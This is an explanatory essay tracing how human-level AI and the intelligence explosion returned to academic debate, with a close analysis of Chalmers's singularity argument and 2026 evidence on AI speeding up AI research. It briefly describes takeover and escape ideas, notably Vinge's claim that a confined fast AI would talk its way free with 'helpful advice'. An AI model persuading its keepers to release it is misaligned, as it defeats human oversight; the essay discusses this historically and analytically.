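# The return of human-level AI to serious scientific discussion in the 2010s

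## How human-level AI left scientific discussion and came back

The founders of AI research in the 1950s aimed to build human-level artificial intelligence, meaning a machine at least as capable as an average human across the range of intellectual tasks. By the mid-1970s few of their successors discussed this goal in public, and for about thirty years most discussion of it came from futurists, science-fiction writers and small online communities. The subject returned to academic journals and university presses between about 2010 and 2019, largely through six people: the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the computer scientists Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stuart Russell, and the physicist Max Tegmark.

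Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle many kinds of problem instead of one, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Some writers, including Hutter, reserve the term for general intelligence at the human level or beyond. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of work on AI and extinction, quotes Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", however it is built. "Singularity" has had several meanings, but in most of this debate it means an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Many AI researchers have expected human-level AI but doubted that such an explosion would follow. An existential risk is a risk of human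 extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

### The founders' aim and the AI winters

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten men to work on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so exactly that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and solve problems that only humans could then solve. They also wanted machines to improve themselves, and thought that a truly intelligent one probably would. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write the programs, and were not very worried about slow computers.

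Pioneers of the field then made confident predictions about when machines would match human abilities. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original sources on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites two by Herbert Simon. In 1957, Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Part of this confidence rested on chess, which many early researchers considered the core of human intellect, so they expected that solving chess would also solve thinking.

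Some of the most-repeated predictions are poor evidence, though. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough physical surroundings and in some kinds of problem solving. The one survey from the period, of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, suggests the field was divided: 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later.

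Governments, meanwhile, were already cutting funding. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a pessimistic review for the British authorities, who then ended support for AI at all but two universities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time. A second boom came in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules for one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. That boom also ended, and a text in the Taylor & Francis catalogue dates the two slumps, which researchers call "AI winters", to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. But Nils Nilsson,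 an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

For human-level AI the second boom made little difference, since its promoters were selling narrow tools. Muehlhauser knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power. Researchers had their reputations to think of. Drew McDermott, himself an AI scientist, wrote in 1976 that the field had "always been on the border of respectability", and the phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their colleagues about overselling. Nilsson later complained that worry about respectability had had a "stultifying effect", pushing people towards programs that assist human thought and away from programs that match it. (The programmer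 Ciro Santilli reproduces the passage in notes on the history of AGI.)

Researchers' silence about human-level AI does not show that they thought it was impossible, however. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into the field during its first sixty years, even if they gave other goals in their grant applications. The count of three forecasts comes from a collection that contractors assembled for an institute close to the futurists, and people with other contacts might have found more.

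### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea that machines might overtake their makers is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and, at some stage, "take control". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a way this could happen.

Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By "ultraintelligent" Good meant able to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The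 first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Good discussed little further.

Good's predicted dates slipped. In 1962 he guessed 1978; in 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before the end of the century; by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. His technical prediction, that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", has held up better. He made it when most of the field was writing programs that manipulated symbols.

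Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann had said that accelerating technology was approaching a "singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) tied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, the point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought such intelligence might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He based his argument mostly on the steady improvement of hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

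Vinge also addressed questions that Good had not. He argued that a ban would fail because every advance in automation gives a competitive advantage, which someone else would take. Confinement would fail too, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. He saw human extinction as one possible result. But he allowed that he might be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress might level off before anything "woke up". Vinge presented these arguments at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre and then published a version in the *Whole Earth Review*, neither of which AI researchers looked to for results.

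Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, reached a far bigger audience. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) became a bestseller, predicted the singularity for 2045, and was much more optimistic that humans would stay in charge. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees had already placed Vinge and Kurzweil, as Burden and colleagues recall, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and compared belief in a singularity to belief in the Rapture. This was a fair summary of how the subject looked to a senior scientist at the time, and Kurzweil's sales probably did not make cautious academics more willing to take it up. But in 2012 Rees helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge.

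### Institutes, conferences and a panel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the futurists' own organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of anyone building one, and in 2012 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. From 2006 it hosted a yearly Singularity Summit, which Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, credits to Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The summits mattered mainly because outsiders came, including Chalmers, who developed his argument in a talk at the 2009 summit.

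Chalmers had first thought about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s, in the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at Indiana University. Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was not enthusiastic about the claims of Kurzweil and Moravec, but he wanted them examined in a university, and organised symposia on them at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in April 2000. The Stanford speakers included Kurzweil, Moravec, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, and the astronomer Frank Drake. Kevin Kelly, who also took part, used the symposium's title for an essay on The Technium, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, and insists that the question was serious. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* praised the event as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years, though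 Foresight is a friendly futurist organisation and its praise may also reflect how few such debates there were.

At Oxford the money came from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded a Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) under Bostrom, enough to employ a few people for three years. The staff at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, catastrophic risks in general, and whole brain emulation (simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour). They turned towards AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to advance and the AI chapter of the book Bostrom was writing on catastrophic risks grew until it became the whole book.

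The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years. In its closing statement, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* gives much the same explanation. Both rely on the institute's side of the story. The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, who describes it as neither unbiased nor complete.

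People who wanted to build general intelligence, not just argue about it, started their own meetings. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues held the first conference on artificial general intelligence at the University of Memphis in 2008, and it became an annual event. The name was meant to contrast with the "narrow" AI that filled the large conferences. Hutter and Schmidhuber, who already took the subject seriously, co-edited the proceedings in 2009 and 2011 respectively.

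The mainstream responded through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. AAAI's published charge to the panel covered the prospect of machines with "human-level" abilities and of machines that surpass human intelligence. *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, all central figures in machine learning and robotics, and David Waltz, who had made one of the three forecasts of the quiet years.

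*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism among the panel's members about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup responsible for these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such "radical outcomes" were. It also wanted more research on ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

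Pueyo cites a suggestion that this scepticism applied only to the runaway, and that the participants took the eventual arrival of human-level AI for granted. They also felt no urgency. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own fast-moving research, whereas AI scientists openly described the pace of their field as somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts who had read Kurzweil.

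### The technical climate after 2012

That complaint about the pace was soon out of date. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections among many simple units, and a "deep" network has many layers of these units. The basic methods dated from the 1980s. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won the main annual contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and within a few years such networks were playing Atari games at human level and had beaten a world champion at Go. Burden and colleagues note that the computing power behind the leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 until 2012, and more than once a year after that.

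In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk given about five years after the panel, Selman described how opinion had changed. In 2009 the general feeling had been that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside were alarmist. By the time of the talk, a good fraction of AI researchers saw human-level AI and beyond as approaching, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that somebody else would supply the perceptual input, which nobody had been able to do. Once perception worked, all those older programs might become useful together.

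Selman added that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, which turned out to need several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Moravec had argued for years that hardware was the bottleneck, and Selman counted deep learning's success as evidence for that view. It did not prove the futurists right about anything else, and researchers still did not agree on what to do.

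Horvitz, too, went beyond reassurance. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) set out a Stanford University programme that grew directly out of the AAAI panel, with a new study planned every five years for a century. Although Horvitz still expected the harm from delayed and missed applications to outweigh worries about losing control of a superintelligence, the programme's research topics include whether this could happen, by what path, and what research might make it less likely.

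### How far it was a revival

Very little of the content was new. The Dartmouth proposers had written about self-improving machines, Turing about machines taking control, Good about an intelligence explosion, and Vinge about why it might be hard to stop. Some academics had also stayed with the subject. Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon, Bostrom published on superintelligence from 1998, and Nilsson published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" in the AAAI's magazine in 2005. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers admits that others had discussed all his main themes at length, though "often in non-academic forums and often in non-rigorous ways".

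In 2010 Chalmers took the discussion to a new setting, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which then ran 26 commentaries on his paper, nine of them by academic philosophers and eight by AI researchers. By Chalmers's own count, about four were wholeheartedly for a singularity, eleven or so leaned that way or were at least sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. People who agree to write about a singularity are not a random sample, and Hutter and Schmidhuber were two of the four enthusiasts. Still, the sceptics now had premises to attack, and some did so in detail. In 2012 the academic publisher Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, which reprinted Horvitz and Selman's report for the AAAI as a chapter. Mainstream AI researchers joined the discussion in large numbers only after deep learning had begun to work. "Revival" therefore describes the public, academic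 argument quite well, but is much less apt for the ambition to build human-level AI, which some researchers had never dropped.

The six came from philosophy, computer science and physics. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind then at the Australian National University, opened the academic debate in 2010 with a paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the same university, had defined general intelligence mathematically in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), and in 2012 he examined whether intelligence can explode. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist and a director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, published his design for a self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine, in 2003 and argued for its relevance in his commentary on Chalmers's paper. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, made his full case in *Superintelligence*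 (2014). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began to warn publicly about superhuman AI in 2014 and set out his views at book length in *Human Compatible* (2019). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, which organised the open letters and conferences of the next few years. He published *Life 3.0* in 2017.

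## Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

Good argued in a single paragraph that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, and for decades few academics thought the argument worth checking. In 2010 Chalmers broke it into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He did not claim to have proved his conclusion, which was weaker than what the futurists had predicted. He argued that machines far more intelligent than any human will exist within a few centuries, unless something prevents it.

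### The premises

Chalmers used three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence: people will build AI before long.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
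3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concluded that AI++ will exist before too long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. He chose loose time limits so that the argument would not depend on anyone's forecast, including his own. He thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

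Every line also includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. If the word covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which is trivial. Under the narrower definition, someone who thinks that people or machines lack the capacity has to dispute a premise. Chalmers admitted that some cases are unclear. A shortage of energy, for example, might count as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

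Chalmers's paper reached a large audience partly because of a conversation at a party. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls talking to Chalmers at the close of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. They agreed that the subject would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. As guest editor, Awret collected enough commentaries for two issues, from philosophers, AI researchers, a psychiatrist, a cultural theorist and a cosmologist. In 2016 Imprint Academic reprinted Chalmers's paper in a book that Awret edited.

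Chalmers counted about 4 of the 26 commentaries as for a singularity, 11 as sympathetic, 3 as mildly sceptical and 7 as wholly sceptical. The remaining one, by the philosopher Richard Brown, was about consciousness and took no side. Chalmers thought that only three of the seven outright sceptics (Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky) had dealt with his premises in any detail, so the tally is little guide to how well the argument itself stood up.

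### Equivalence: can people build human-level AI?

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is based on brain emulation. The brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that follow physical laws, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The emulation would behave about as intelligently as a human, so it would be AI.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus had also denied that ordinary computation could capture it. Chalmers answered that his argument did not require an AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses an exotic physical process, engineers could build a device that uses it too. This answer defends the premise but weakens a later step. Much of the case for rapid progress after human-level AI assumes that the AI runs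 on hardware that keeps getting faster, and nobody knows whether hardware built around an unknown quantum process would keep improving in this way.

John Searle argued that a program can produce the right outputs without understanding anything, just as someone who knows no Chinese could follow a rulebook well enough to give sensible written answers in Chinese. If so, even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because he measured intelligence purely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. A machine that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. The argument could still be resisted by claiming that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for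 this strong version of it and left the matter open.

Bringsjord drew on the theory of computation. No ordinary computer, however fast, can solve certain mathematical problems, but a hypothetical "super-Turing" machine could solve some of them. Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a super-Turing machine, so a chain of machines that starts from ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also held that humans are already super-Turing, which would rule out even human-level AI. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within the class of ordinary computation, so that class could also include intelligence well above Einstein's. He added that a computer that can manipulate physical materials might build a device whose behaviour it could not itself compute, and that if humans have super-Turing powers through some natural process, engineers could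 use the same process. The first reply seems sufficient, because Bringsjord's main argument treats intelligence as a matter of computational class, and no one else in the debate used the term that way.

Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to emulate and evolution too complex to imitate. In reply, Chalmers relied on his generous time limit, allowing one century for simulating individual cells and their connections, a second for whatever structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He gave a similar answer to commentators who feared that AI would lack embodiment or culture, saying that if human intelligence needs a body and a society, people can simulate those too. Both answers would be much weaker if "before long" meant decades.

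The second argument for equivalence is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a problem with this in their commentary. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering how hard it was to evolve would have to live on one of those planets. The fact that it evolved on Earth is therefore weak evidence that it evolved easily.

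Shulman and Bostrom also tried to repair the argument. Octopuses are fairly intelligent and evolved separately from vertebrates, and such repeated evolution of intelligence is harder to attribute to observer selection. They discussed a disputed rule of probability, the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist and so supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to both points, but he still reduced the evolutionary argument to a supporting role and relied mainly on the emulation argument.

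### Extension: from average to beyond the best

The case for the second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, AI+ follows almost by definition.

Not all methods of creating human-level intelligence are extendible. Biological reproduction does it every day, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because past a certain point, making an emulation of an ordinary brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. This is a problem for the argument, since emulation was Chalmers's main reason to believe the first premise. He answered that emulations would help people find another method. Researchers could run them faster, group them in large clusters, modify them, or learn from them how thinking works.

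The difficulty hardly arose in practice. Chalmers had listed four possible routes to AI: emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program directly. He thought only the last was unlikely to succeed. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning, which he had described as likely to be extendible because people can improve the learning algorithm and prolong the learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes most present methods as ways of harnessing one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Developers have repeatedly improved their models by enlarging and refining that process.

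Chalmers did not find it very plausible that humans are at or near the limit of possible intelligence, or that people can build machines only up to their own level, though an opponent could still argue either. McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Awret notes that McDermott had particular doubts about hardware, where breakthroughs are discontinuous and hard to predict. Chalmers answered that the second premise needs only a small, finite extension. Under his definitions, the extension is a little larger than "small" suggests. AI starts at the level of an average person and AI+ begins above the most intelligent one, so the extension has to cover the whole upper half of the human range.

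### Amplification: the step that carries the argument

For the third premise, Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a proof by induction. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its human or machine creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and each later system can do the same, then enough generations will produce AI++.

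The argument depends almost entirely on the repetition implied by "and so on". Chalmers supports this step with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers the thesis the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack.

The outcome depends heavily on how much each generation improves on the last. The table gives intelligence as a multiple of its starting level under three assumptions about this improvement.

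| Gain per generation | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 49 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.61 | 2.59 | 107 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Levels off at about 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.55 | No limit, but extremely slow |

With constant gains of 10%, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. If the gains halve each time, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting level, and almost all the improvement comes in the first five generations. In the third row, a case he did not discuss, intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold increase would take roughly 60 billion billion generations. A defender of the argument therefore has to show both that improvement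 never stops and that the gains do not shrink too quickly.

The arithmetic does not determine how long a generation lasts, so Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The extreme case is a speed explosion, a runaway increase in computing speed, which need not bring greater intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a brief version of the argument in 1996. If AIs design the chips they run on, and each doubling of speed takes two years of their own working time, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling also brings a 10% gain in intelligence, speed and intelligence both go to infinity in those four years. Chalmers notes that physics would stop this well short of infinity. The calculation also assumes that designing a better machine takes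 only thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

Another problem is the meaning of "10% more intelligent". IQ scores have no true zero, so percentages of them are meaningless. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to scales that match intuitive judgements reasonably well.

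He then offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence" and uses two capacities instead. G is a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, and H is something people care about, such as skill at a certain kind of reasoning. G(x) is how much of G a system x has, and G′(x) is the highest level of G in any system x can create. Chalmers first assumes that humans can create something with more G than they have, so G′(humans) is greater than G(humans). He also assumes that, among the systems descended from humans in this way, whenever one has more G than another by some ratio, its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio.

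To derive the explosion, let δ now stand for the ratio of the first new system's G to that of humans, and suppose that it is 1.1. Since the new system has 1.1 times as much G as its creators, it can create a system with at least 1.1 times as much G as anything they could create, and therefore at least 1.1 times as much as itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least 1.1 to the power n. The connection between G and H can be looser, because the argument only requires that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. For example, if G grows by 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase in H takes 49 generations if H rises in proportion to G, and 73 if it requires a thousandfold increase in G.

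This version avoids the objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence. It also shows that an explosion in one capacity spreads to others only if they are connected. Programming ability may well go along with scientific ability. Chalmers was less sure that it goes along with the capacity to be happy, although a better designer might at least be better at creating happy systems. But the second assumption about G restates the proportionality thesis more exactly, and the formal version gives no new reason to believe it.

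### The objections to amplification

McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, as in the second row of the table. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each generation has to beat the previous one by at least δ. Chalmers is right about the logic, but McDermott can make nearly the same objection by denying that each generation will improve by that much. Chalmers agreed that the real question was whether each generation would, and complained that McDermott had ignored the reasons he had given for his answer.

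Chalmers gave two main reasons. The first is that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to produce huge differences in what people design. Turing's brain was similar to an average person's, yet he designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The second is that a designer can spot a promising design quite different from its current one and move straight to it, as well as making small improvements. Neither reason shows that the gains continue for dozens of generations. The Turing example also leaves out the mathematicians and engineers whose work he built on.

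Chalmers had a fallback for anyone who doubted the amplification premise. McDermott was willing to grant that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems. If they ran fast enough, they could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Chalmers thought such a group would be at least as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, even if the systems became no more intelligent. This is a strong point about how much could change, but it doesn't defend the amplification premise.

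Two other commentators objected to the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson found it too weak to be interesting because human intelligence is already rising. IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy have also developed, so superintelligence would come eventually in any case. Chalmers replied that his conclusion included a time limit. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might bring humans to the level of AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a mouse and a human. Daniel Dennett objected that any human measure of intelligence will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, and that Dennett had given no reason to reject any premise.

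A schoolteacher in an audience at Berkeley gave the best illustration of the weak point. Suppose someone trains a "superteacher", who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers, who told the story himself, suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would soon cause diminishing returns. He thought a defender could argue that AI design is different, but the two arguments have the same form, so that defence has to rest on facts about AI design.

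Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on proportionality. Awret's summary suggests that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander came close by arguing that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers's reply instead addresses Aleksander's claims that existing AI shows human-level AI to be far off and that designing a superhuman mind would require complete knowledge of one's own.

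In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible growth assumptions. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, keeping up the steady doubling of components on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress in any complex system tends to be held back by its slowest part, and physical limits also eventually constrain growth. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement in results.

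Thorstad's evidence shifts the burden of proof, since it consists of actual growth rates and Chalmers had offered mainly intuitions and one comparison with Turing. But it is not decisive, because the chip industry could only add researchers by hiring people, while an AI company can add them by running more copies of a program, and each improvement in the program improves all the copies. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on whether the supply of research ability can grow faster than the problems get harder.

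### Proportionality and the evidence of 2026

For most of the debate nobody could test this, because until recently machines did very little AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's own research is done by AI, including its Claude models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

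By August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. These percentages come from a model's assessment of a model's contribution, so the exact values are somewhat suspect, but the direction of change is probably right.

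The estimate supports Chalmers's passing remark that the recursive process need not wait for human-level AI. It does not test proportionality, or whether a more capable model is a correspondingly better designer. Two of Anthropic's internal tests come closer to doing so. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the company asks every new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

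Research judgement improved much less. In a second test, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and Anthropic compared its choices with the human researchers'. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test used moments just before a researcher took a wrong turn, which made the human easier to beat. Design ability therefore improved much faster where a computer can measure success immediately than where someone has to decide what is worth trying.

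The broadest evidence is about the overall pace of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

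The estimate is less firm than that interval suggests. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to Thorstad's argument.

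Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research ability it took if the pace of progress did double. Capabilities grow from both more training compute and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. On a simple model in which the two matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, so between four and nine times. Sustaining the new pace takes still more, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, settles on a very uncertain tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

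On Cotra's figures, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of research. If the next doubling also took ten times the labour, going four times as fast would take about a hundred times the original labour. On these figures, Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, and Yudkowsky's assumption that research consists only of thinking is badly wrong. But Cotra draws an alarming conclusion from them, because the extra labour comes from models that keep improving. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. An explosion is possible despite steep diminishing returns, as long as each improvement in the models adds more labour than the next improvement requires.

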